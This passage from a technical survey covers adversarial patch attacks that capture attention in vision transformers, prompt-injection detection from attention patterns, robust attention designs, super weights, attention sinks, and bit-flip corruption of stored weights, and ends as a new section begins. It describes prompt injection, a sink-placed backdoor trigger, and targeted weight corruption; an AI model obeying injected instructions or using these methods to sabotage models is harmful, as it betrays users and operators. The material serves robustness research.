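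The softmax example shows how a gradient can be misleading here. The slope of the share $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.005 when all scores are equal. Extrapolating from that slope, a lead of 8 would give the key a share of 4.5%, but the true share is 94%. The slope is also close to zero when another token already has nearly all the weight, a condition researchers call saturation.

Lovisotto and colleagues therefore aimed at the scores before softmax. For the key $k_*$ of the altered patch, they added to the attack's usual objective the average score

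$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_*}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

which is linear in the key and so doesn't flatten out. They combined the heads and layers with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum e^{x}$, which lets the attack concentrate on the most vulnerable ones. Another version counts only the class token's query.

In a simulation, an attacker could alter one token and had to make at least 95% of the queries place at least 99% of their attention on that token. This capture took a smaller change when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the average of the inputs was further from zero.

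Training seems to create some of these conditions. The largest factor by which the product of the query and key matrices can stretch a vector was 0.80 in the first layer before training, 61 in the trained ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, a model of the same size with different training. But this measure doesn't predict which model is more vulnerable to the attacks, because DeiT-B withstood them much better than ViT-B.

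### One patch among 196

In the main experiment, the attacker altered a 16 by 16 pixel square in the top left corner of each of 1,000 images. The square coincided with one of the model's patches. The attacker had full access to the model and could change the pixels in the square without limit. Models marked 384 take larger images, so the square covers 0.17% of their input instead of 0.5%. The table gives accuracy in percent under the version of the attack that targets the class token's attention.

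| Model | No attack | Ordinary gradient attack | Attack also targeting attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 80.6 | 49.0 | – |

Ordinary gradient attacks, which don't target attention, caused most of the loss in accuracy. One reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0% to 3.1%, even though gradient attacks may mostly miss the attention weights. Targeting attention lowered accuracy by up to 11.3 more points, but by only 1.1 in DeiT-B-384. On DeiT-B, targeting every token's attention slightly weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 19.3%.

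The ordinary attack in the table uses momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. Without momentum, it left ViT-B with 13.5% accuracy, and adding the attention target lowered this to 2.6%. A better optimizer can therefore achieve part of the attention target's gain.

The appendix to *Give Me Your Attention* repeats the class-token attack with smaller squares.

| Side of the square, in pixels | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
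|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 24.2 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 38.0 | 52.8 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 65.3 |

At 8 pixels, the square covers 0.13% of the image and a quarter of one patch, yet ViT-B still loses 35 points. ViT-B and DeiT-B use the same kind of attention and the same patch size, so the differences between them suggest that attention does not have a single vulnerability common to all models.

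Moving the 16-pixel square to the center changed the Transformers' accuracy by about five points at most under the class-token attack. The same move lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1% under the ordinary attack. These results fit the idea that attention carries information equally well over any distance, while a convolutional network is more vulnerable when the square is near the object.

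The attack's success depends heavily on its details. Lovisotto and colleagues rescaled the keys and queries before computing the scores, so that heads with large vectors didn't dominate. Without this step, ViT-B kept about 80% accuracy. When they targeted attention in only one layer of ViT-B, accuracy fell to 0.0% for layer 1 but only to 39.1% for layer 2, a much weaker attack than one with no attention target at all. Someone who tried only one of the weaker versions might have concluded that the model was robust.

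The clearest evidence that one token can affect the whole image comes from DETR, which locates objects by passing the output of a convolutional network to a Transformer. Its accuracy is usually measured by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect. In 100 images, the researchers altered a square covering less than 0.64% of the picture and ignored any object that lay mostly under it. The version of DETR with a ResNet-101 scored 54.4 on unaltered images, 31.8 under the ordinary attack and 2.1 when the attack also targeted attention in the first Transformer layer. Targeting only that layer's attention, and not the final output, also lowered the score to 2.1. The smaller version with a ResNet-50 lost less accuracy, falling from 53.0 to 34.9 under the ordinary attack and to 21.0 when the attack also targeted attention.

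### Patch-Fool and the strength of the change

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack, developed at about the same time. The attack chooses which patch to alter by adding up the attention each patch receives in the fifth layer. It then changes that patch to raise both the model's loss and the patch's attention weights, measured after softmax.

Altering one randomly chosen patch reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 24.8% on 2,500 images. Choosing the patch by attention reduced it to 22.1%, and adding the attention objective reduced it to 19.0%. As in the work of Lovisotto and colleagues, most of the harm came from altering a whole patch freely. Simply summing the two objectives weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 63.5%, because their gradients often conflicted. The attack worked only after Fu and colleagues adjusted for this conflict.

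Lovisotto and colleagues tested Patch-Fool's objective with their own optimizer and a fixed patch position. It reduced accuracy to 17.5% on ViT-B and 52.9% on DeiT-B, a smaller drop than the ordinary attack with no attention target caused. This would be expected if gradients through softmax are too small to be useful, although the test compares only the objectives, not the complete attacks.

Patch-Fool also helps explain why earlier studies found Transformers more robust than CNNs. Fu and colleagues limited how far each pixel in a single patch could change. With a limit of 8 gray levels, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128 levels, ResNet-50 did better, with 24.6% against 14.5% for DeiT-S. The order also reversed when the attack changed many pixels in one patch instead of a few. In their example images, an ordinary small-change attack hardly altered DeiT-S's attention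 maps, while Patch-Fool altered them visibly.

The softmax arithmetic may explain this. A small change that raises a key's score by 1 leaves its share of the attention near 1%, whereas a larger change that raises the score by 5 gives it almost half. If so, attention somewhat resists weak disturbances but fails abruptly under a strong one in the right place.

### Inserted text and the user's instruction

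Language models face a related problem called prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in material that the model processes, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it instead of the user's instruction. Adversarial text can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured how much attention the last token of a prompt gives to the user's instruction. They chose the last token because it most directly influences the answer. In certain heads, attention moved from the user's instruction to the inserted one, a shift they call the distraction effect. Among the several styles of attack they compared, the more successful ones drew more attention away from the user's instruction.

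They turned this into a detector that averages the attention on the instruction over the heads that best separate attacks from normal prompts. They found these heads using 30 harmless sentences, with and without a simple inserted instruction. In Llama 3 8B, about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) qualified.

The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing scores 0.5. On a public set of short prompts, the detector scored 0.99 with the selected heads of Llama 3 8B and 0.82 with all the model's heads. On four other models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

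The effect is much less regular when a model works as an agent and reads long outputs from software tools. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the same detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data an agent retrieves during tasks such as banking. Averaged over the five models, AUROC was 0.97 on the short prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo. Choosing the heads using AgentDojo examples raised the AgentDojo average only to 0.62.

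Attention still contained information about the attacks. A classifier that gave each head its own positive or negative weight reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples. In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention under attack, the opposite of distraction. Such heads contributed almost nothing to the classifier on the short prompts. The exact percentage is uncertain because the AgentDojo test had only 51 examples, and the direction of the change was unstable for about a quarter of the heads when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data.

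Length may be part of the explanation, since the tool outputs were far longer than the short prompts. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered attention to the instruction only slightly, but they tested this with short-prompt tasks. Kawasaki and Lee also point to the structure of tool outputs, but their experiments don't separate its effect from that of length. The classifier trained on other kinds of attack scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo, so there is no sign yet of a universal attention pattern for injected text.

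These measurements don't show that the shift in attention causes the model to follow the inserted text, since a model that has begun to process a new instruction would probably give it more attention anyway. Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, tested causation more directly, though for word changes that fool a classifier and not for prompt injection. They reran altered texts that BERT had misclassified, using the attention weights from the original texts. In a fully fine-tuned BERT, this restored the correct label for 87–91% of the texts, depending on the attack. In two versions with most of BERT's weights frozen, the ranges were 76–83% and 94–100%.

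This is good evidence that the attention weights matter, but it probably overstates their role. The borrowed weights come from the original text, so they carry information about its content. Many of the altered texts were also fragile. Only 26–58% fooled another model trained on the same data, so other disturbances to the model might also have corrected its output on some of them. Replacing the weights with those from an unrelated text would be a useful control.

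### Repairs to the attention calculation

Several researchers have tried to make attention itself more robust. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) limits the influence of outlying values with a method called ProAttention. *Elliptical Attention* (Nielsen, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2024) changes how much each component of the queries and keys counts toward a score. Dynamic attention, a method from Shen and colleagues, masks or weakens some of the tokens that receive the most attention.

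| Repair | Weakness it addresses | Cost | Tests against informed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttention | One distant value can pull the average toward it | No retraining; running time rises from 6.1 to 14.3 ms in BERT | Attacks aimed at the defended model, for a chatbot and for graph networks |
| Elliptical Attention | Noise counts equally in every component | Trained from scratch in the tests; little extra computation | Standard attacks that use the defended model's gradients |
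| Dynamic attention | Altered words attract too much attention | No retraining | Attackers who query the defended model or have a copy of it |

ProAttention starts from the fact that a head's ordinary output is the point $z$ that minimizes $\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$. Squaring the distance gives faraway values a strong pull. Hou and colleagues replace the square with a penalty that levels off, and approximate the solution by recomputing the average about three times with adjusted weights:

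$$z'=\frac{\sum_j a_jw_jv_j}{\sum_j a_jw_j},\qquad w_j=\max\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j-z\rVert}-\frac1\gamma,\ 0\right).$$

A value further than $\gamma$ from the current average gets no weight at all.

A robust average should be able to discount a captured token that holds a minority of the attention, but not one that holds most of it. Using the shares from the softmax example, suppose the captured token's value is 10, all other values are 0, and $\gamma=10$. With 43% of the attention, the captured token pulls the ordinary average to 4.3. Three rounds of the robust calculation, starting from 4.3, bring it down to about 0.14. With 94% of the attention, the ordinary average is 9.4, and a single round moves it to almost exactly 10, because the unaltered tokens have become the outliers.

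ProAttention raised BERT's accuracy at classifying news stories from 19.7% to 39.2% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. It lowered accuracy on unaltered text by one point. Training BERT on attacked examples instead gave 42.1%, and combining the two methods gave 56.8%. Under another attack, TextBugger, ProAttention raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by only 1.8 points.

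On small images, ProAttention raised a ViT's accuracy from 0.3% to 33.4% under PGD with changes of up to eight gray levels. This may overstate the improvement, since the adjusted weights are zero beyond $\gamma$ and give the attacker no gradient to follow. When Hou and colleagues attacked the defended model directly in a graph classification task, ProAttention still raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.5% at the largest attack budget. The image tests used small changes to the whole picture, so they don't show whether ProAttention would stop a patch designed to capture attention.

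Elliptical Attention replaces the score $q\cdot k$ with $q^\top Mk$, where $M$ is a diagonal matrix. Each entry $m_i$ is at most 1 and reflects how much component $i$ of the value vectors changes from one layer to the next. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the greatest effect of noise in component $i$ on the attention weights is proportional to $m_i$, which limits the effect of noise in less relevant components, where $m_i$ is small. An attacker can still perturb the components whose $m_i$ is close to 1.

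In tests, Elliptical Attention clearly helped against damage that ignores the model, but only marginally against a strong attack that uses the model's gradients. In a language model of 44 million weights, replacing 2.5% of the words at random with a meaningless token raised perplexity from 34.3 to 74.6 with ordinary attention, and from 32.0 to 52.6 with Elliptical Attention. In a small image Transformer, Elliptical Attention raised accuracy against AutoAttack with changes of one gray level only from 26.1% to 27.5%. Against SPSA, an attack that works without gradients, it raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.6%.

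Dynamic attention ranks the tokens in each layer by the total attention they receive. In the fully fine-tuned BERT, it then masks the highest-ranked tokens, randomly choosing how many for each layer and run, between 10% and 20% of the text's length. The number varies because an attacker could adapt to a fixed rule with a few more queries. High attention alone doesn't indicate an attack, since trained models often give a large share to a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. The method exempts special tokens such as BERT's class token.

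How well dynamic attention works depends on what the attacker can do. Shen and colleagues used TextFooler to prepare altered product reviews that all fooled an undefended copy of BERT. Only 33% of them also fooled the defended model, and texts prepared on a defended copy succeeded 25% of the time. But when the attacker could query the defended model and observe its confidence, dynamic attention raised TextFooler's success rate from 47.5% to 52.9%, although the attack needed 651 queries on average instead of 379. In one of the versions with frozen weights, dynamic attention lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack from 78.5% to 67.3%. In the fully fine-tuned model, leaving dropout switched on worked better than dynamic attention against the querying attacker, who succeeded 45.2% of the time, but worse against texts from the undefended copy, which succeeded 46.6% of the time.

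## The few weights and activations a model depends on

A successful patch attack makes most tokens attend to one altered token. Even without an attack, many heads in ordinary language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers have traced this pattern to a handful of weights in an early layer, which produce a few extremely large numbers in the vectors of one or two tokens. These numbers persist in the residual stream through most of the network, and attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry them. Damaging the weights, or the large numbers where they first appear, can ruin a model that would survive the loss of whole layers elsewhere.

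### Massive activations

An activation here is one component of one token's vector in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The vectors for a short sentence have about 40,000 components at each layer, of which at most four are massive. These always occupy the same two of the 4,096 positions in a vector, and they appear only at the first token and at the first period or line break.

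Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. To find out whether the model needs them, the researchers changed them in the layer where they first appear:

- Setting all four to zero sent Llama 2 7B's perplexity to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0% to 36.8%. Guessing would score about 40%.
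- Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero caused no drop in performance.
- Setting the four to their average values left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%.

The last result shows that the exact values of the massive activations carry almost no information about the text. The activations work as a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input. Among image models, CLIP and DINOv2 have massive activations with the same role, but MAE has none.

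In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations arise in layer 1 (counting from 0) and disappear in layer 30, the second to last. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the layers in between add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected components. One or a few late layers then cancel the large values by adding equally large ones of the opposite sign.

This helps explain how a model can be both redundant and fragile. Deleting a middle layer removes one small term from the sum in the residual stream and leaves the massive activations in place, but if their source is deleted, no later layer replaces them. Many of the experiments on layer order left that source alone. Calvo González and colleagues, for example, ran only layers 4 to 29 of Llama 2 7B in parallel pairs, which left the layer that creates the massive activations and the layer that cancels them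 undisturbed.

### The weights that produce them

The MLP in Llama models has three weight matrices instead of the basic two. It computes

$$\operatorname{MLP}(h)=W_{\text{down}}\Big(\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\Big),$$

where $h$ is the token's normalized vector, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU does very little to the tokens that go on to develop massive activations. Each component of the output is then roughly a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$. In the affected components $k$, a single direction $s$ dominates this sum, so that

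$$\operatorname{MLP}(h)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the weights, and $d$ appears because a normalized vector has length $\sqrt d$. Squaring the cosine makes the effect abrupt, so a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets a value 100 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05. All the affected components have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

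The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are always 1 and attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns its vector toward $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so anywhere else. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention transforms them in a similar way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge within one layer.

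In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations to individual weights. Each output of the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ is a sum of thousands of products, each an input times a weight. At a massive activation, one product dominates because both its input and its weight are unusually large. Yu and colleagues call that weight a super weight. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight they found is in the layer where Sun, Chen and colleagues had located massive activations, and it feeds the same component.

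They then removed weights from the first-generation LLaMA 7B by setting them to zero. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, accuracy on one of them (LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage), and perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text.

| Change | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
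| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Removing a single weight, called the super weight, did far more damage than removing 7,000 others, some of which were larger. Yu and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as guessing, which slightly overstates the damage, since guessing would average about 29% on these benchmarks. But the model could no longer write coherent text. Before the removal, it gave "cold" a probability of 81% as the next word after "Summer is hot. Winter is". Afterward, its top choice was "the", at 9%.

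Restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the model in another way, perhaps because it changes the same component at every token and not just the first. Making the super weight somewhat larger slightly improved accuracy.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions doesn't change where they are. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* covers models that send each token to a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. A very small number of these experts are similarly pivotal.

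### Does every model have super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models using the weight positions that Yu and colleagues published. Removing one weight from Mistral 7B raised its perplexity to infinity and lowered its accuracy on a set of four-option science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%. Removing two from the small model OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Multiple-choice accuracy can stay fairly high even when removing a weight has severely damaged the model, as it can when a layer is removed.

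In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, removing two weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this experiment can't show that because they chose the weights by size. Yu and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in activations instead, and had already found that most large weights are expendable. Llama 3.1 8B is also closely related to Llama 3 8B, in which removing three of the published weights was catastrophic. A fair test would search the newer models using Yu and colleagues' method.

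Subramanian and colleagues provide better evidence that the critical positions depend on the model rather than the text. When they ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes every time. They also trained only the largest weights, which are mostly in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices. Training 4,096 of these lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions from 60.7% to 26.3%, about what guessing gives. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.2%. Changing the wrong few thousand weights can evidently ruin a model's accuracy, even when the changes come from training meant to reduce its error.

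### Scoring the influence of every weight

The search for super weights finds one kind of critical weight. A more general approach scores every weight by its influence on the output. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, propose a measure called first-order local influence (FI) and conclude that a small subset of parameters contributes disproportionately to a model's brittleness. For a single weight $w$ and a question with several possible answers $y$, the measure reduces to

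$$\operatorname{FI}(w)=\frac{\big(\partial_w\log P(\hat y)\big)^2}{\sum_y P(y)\,\big(\partial_w\log P(y)\big)^2},$$

where $\hat y$ is the answer the model prefers. The numerator is the squared rate at which the log probability of that answer changes with the weight, and the denominator measures how fast the whole set of probabilities changes. Averaging over many questions gives a score for the weight.

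Dai and colleagues designed FI so that rescaling a weight doesn't change its score. When FI is computed for single weights, a weight that moves every log probability 1,000 times as fast as another therefore gets the same score, because the factor cancels. FI depends on how a change is distributed among the answers but not on its overall size, so the formula alone gives little reason to expect it to find the most damaging weights.

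When Dai and colleagues set the highest-scoring 1% of weights in Qwen2 7B to zero, its accuracy on MMLU geography questions fell below chance. Removing 5% of the weights, chosen at random from the lower-scoring ones, made little difference.

The contrast between random and targeted removal was weaker when models had to write. Their output was measured by its word overlap with a reference, on a scale where the intact model scores 1. In five models, removing 6% of the weights at random lowered the overlap to between 0.40 and 0.59, and removing the highest-scoring 6% lowered it to between 0.09 and 0.52. The difference between the two methods was large in Qwen2 7B (0.41 against 0.09) but small in Llama 2 13B (0.59 against 0.52).

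The size of the "small subset" also differs greatly between the studies. One percent of a 7-billion-weight model is 70 million weights, whereas Yu and colleagues removed one. If the top 1% includes a super weight, removing that weight alone might account for the collapse. Repeating the test with any super weights left in place would show whether the other high-scoring weights matter too.

### How large activations become attention sinks

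Normalization links massive activations to attention sinks, the uninformative tokens that draw a large share of attention. In Llama 2 7B, for example, a vector with massive activations has 4,096 components, two of them at roughly 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest around 0.2. Normalization rescales it to a length of 64. The two large components become 55 and 32, and the others shrink to about 0.004, so hardly anything remains of the token's own content. A token whose two large components are both a third as large ends up with almost the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between such tokens after the layer that creates the massive activations.

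These tokens therefore have nearly the same key in every text. In many heads, the other tokens' queries cluster in a region where this key scores higher than any other. Training has put the key near the average query, and the patch attacks in the last section exploit the same geometry by moving an altered key toward that average.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are both unusually short. The key's high attention score comes from its direction, not its length. Because the value is short, a head attending to the first token adds very little to the residual stream.

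Sinks are more common in larger models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads whose attention to the first token averages more than 80%. These made up 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This may partly explain why He and colleagues could remove so many attention parts from a 70B model without harm, but fewer from an 8B one.

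Although a sink contributes little content, losing it can badly damage a model's performance. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that blocking attention to a single sink token severely degraded Llama 3.1 8B. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens in parallel instead of generating them from left to right, performed competitively even with ten sink tokens blocked.

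Training also affects how much a model depends on a particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on text that always began with a special marker. When they left the marker out at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, raising perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. In models trained without a fixed marker, the sink formed at whatever token came first, and adding or omitting a marker hardly changed the loss. However, in one such model, trained with markers between documents and attention limited to tokens in the same document, omitting the marker lowered the share of heads with a sink from 83% to 50%.

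### Why models learn sinks

One explanation is that a sink lets a head have almost no effect. Softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant, but attention to a token with a very short value vector adds little to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector in the text, and the apostrophe has the longest.

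Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also have a broader purpose, to keep the vectors of different tokens from growing too alike as layers repeatedly average them. They derive a limit on how strongly a small change in token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}.$$

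The change can travel along any path of tokens through the layers. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight on one step of the path, summed over heads, with an extra term if the step stays on the same token. $C$ is a constant of the network. If a sink takes 90% of every head's attention, each step between two other tokens has a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have, and a path with two such steps has a hundredth.

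On this account, sinks make a model more robust to changes in its input. Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more without the start marker. However, Gemma evidently relies on that marker, so leaving it out may disrupt the model in other ways that also spread the change. The bound also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't cover attacks that work by changing them.

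Evidence is mixed on whether longer training texts produce more sinks. Barbero and colleagues predicted that they would, and in models of 120 million weights they found almost no sinks with texts of 128 tokens and many more with longer ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models and found similar levels of sinks with maximum text lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens. When they trained a model only on predictions at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens, sinks became much rarer. If sinks were mainly a defense against mixing over long texts, they should have been most useful in that model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude instead that sinks let some heads concentrate on nearby words.

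Others regard sinks as a by-product of the architecture. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax makes them unavoidable on tasks that require a response only when a trigger appears. This is compatible with the idea that sinks let a head do nothing, since softmax makes the head put its unused attention somewhere. Massive activations are more plausibly a by-product, because changing the normalization removes them but leaves the sinks.

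### Designs that remove them

The following results come from the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a strong sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each part of a layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
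| Gate that depends on the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that is the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Training only on positions beyond 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A model can have sinks without massive activations, or massive activations with few sinks. The two gated designs also support the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing. A gate multiplies the head's output by learned factors and can reduce that output when it isn't needed. Sinks nearly disappear when the gate's setting depends on the token's current vector, but persist when the setting is fixed.

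*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same result at a larger scale, with no attention sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another modification, V-scale, which weakens the training signal that flows through the values. It suppresses massive activations but not sinks. An older approach gives every head its own learned key and value as an explicit bias. When Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 this way, it performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

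One motive for these designs is quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. If 8-bit numbers share one scale from −2,600 to 2,600, each step is about 20, and typical activations of 0.2 all round to zero. Removing the extreme values allows much finer steps.

Removing attention sinks and massive activations may not make a model more robust to damaged weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured perplexity, sinks and activations, but they didn't corrupt the weights of their redesigned models or attack their inputs. An explicit bias in each head might help, because one damaged number would then affect a single head instead of every head that uses the same sink. But a gated model could depend just as heavily on a few weights in its gates. A direct test would be to train a standard and a gated model on the same data, find the weight in each whose corruption does the most harm, and compare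 the harm.

The effect on input robustness is just as uncertain. If Barbero and colleagues are right, removing sinks could let changes in one token spread further, unless the gates limit mixing equally well. But attackers can also exploit sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger phrase, that lasts longer when the trigger is placed where sinks form.

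## Random and targeted bit errors in stored weights

Yu and colleagues ruined a language model by setting one super weight to zero. Faulty memory can also corrupt a weight by flipping one of its bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The harm depends on which bit of the weight flips and where the weight is in the network. Models that store their weights as 8-bit integers usually still work after hundreds of thousands or even millions of random flips, but a single well-chosen flip can make them useless.

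### What one flip does to a number

LLMs usually store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers or, to save memory, as smaller integers. In FP16, one of the 16-bit formats, a weight has a sign bit $s$, five bits for an exponent $e$ and ten for a fraction $f$. Its value is normally

$$w=(-1)^s\times2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

The weight 0.01 is about $1.28\times2^{-7}$, so $e$ is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit makes it 11000, or 24, and the weight becomes $1.28\times2^{9}$, about 655. BF16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a small weight by $2^{128}$ instead of $2^{16}$.

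An 8-bit integer (INT8) has no exponent, so flipping one bit can make a weight badly wrong but not enormous. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes 3 (00000011) to −125 (10000011). To recover the weight, the model multiplies the integer by a scale shared by a group of weights. The scale normally puts the group's largest weight near 127, so this flip changes a weight by about as much as the largest weight in its group.

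| Format | Weight before | Bit flipped | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.01 | Top exponent bit | about 655 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Sign | −0.5 |
| FP16 | 0.5 | Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| BF16 | 0.01 | Top exponent bit | about $3.4\times10^{36}$ |
| INT8 | 3 | Top bit | −125 |
| INT8 | 3 | Lowest bit | 2 |

### How the error spreads

Suppose a flip adds $\delta$ to the weight that connects input component $j$ of a matrix to output component $k$. For token $i$, the output then changes by

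$$\Delta y_{ik}=x_{ij}\,\delta.$$

Liu and Chen use this formula in *Rotated Robustness* (2026) to explain why the position of the flipped weight matters so much. In OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, one component of the input to an early MLP reaches about 6, while the components around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in a weight that multiplies the large component changes the output about 30 times as much as the same flip in a weight that multiplies a component of 0.2.

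Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *GenBFA*, the preprint of *AttentionBreaker*, illustrate their attack with a flip in a query matrix. Such a flip changes one component of the query in one head, at every token. If token $t$ has the value $k_{tk}$ in that component of its key, the score it gets from token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta s_{it}=\frac{x_{ij}\,\delta\,k_{tk}}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

If $x_{ij}=0.2$, $k_{tk}=1$ and $d_k=128$, an INT8 flip with $\delta=0.5$ changes the score by 0.009, too little to matter. An FP16 flip that turns 0.01 into 655 changes it by 11.6. This multiplies the token's attention by about 100,000 relative to a token whose key is zero in that component.

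Even when a bit flip in the query or key matrix badly distorts the attention weights, softmax limits the harm, because the head still outputs a weighted average of its value vectors. Unless the arithmetic overflows, that average can't be longer than the longest value vector. Softmax doesn't limit the harm from a flip in the value matrix in this way, because that flip changes the value vectors themselves.

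MLPs have no such limit either. If the flip is in $W_{\text{down}}$, the last MLP matrix, the error at each token is $\delta$ times the activation of one hidden unit, which can be very large at tokens with massive activations. This error is added directly to one component of the residual stream, which feeds every later layer. A flip in an earlier MLP matrix gives one hidden unit the wrong value, and $W_{\text{down}}$ spreads the error over the whole stream.

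Nazari and colleagues cite a study of translation models that fits this account. In that study, flipping a single bit in certain weights outside the query and key matrices brought translation quality close to zero.

### Random flips and chosen ones

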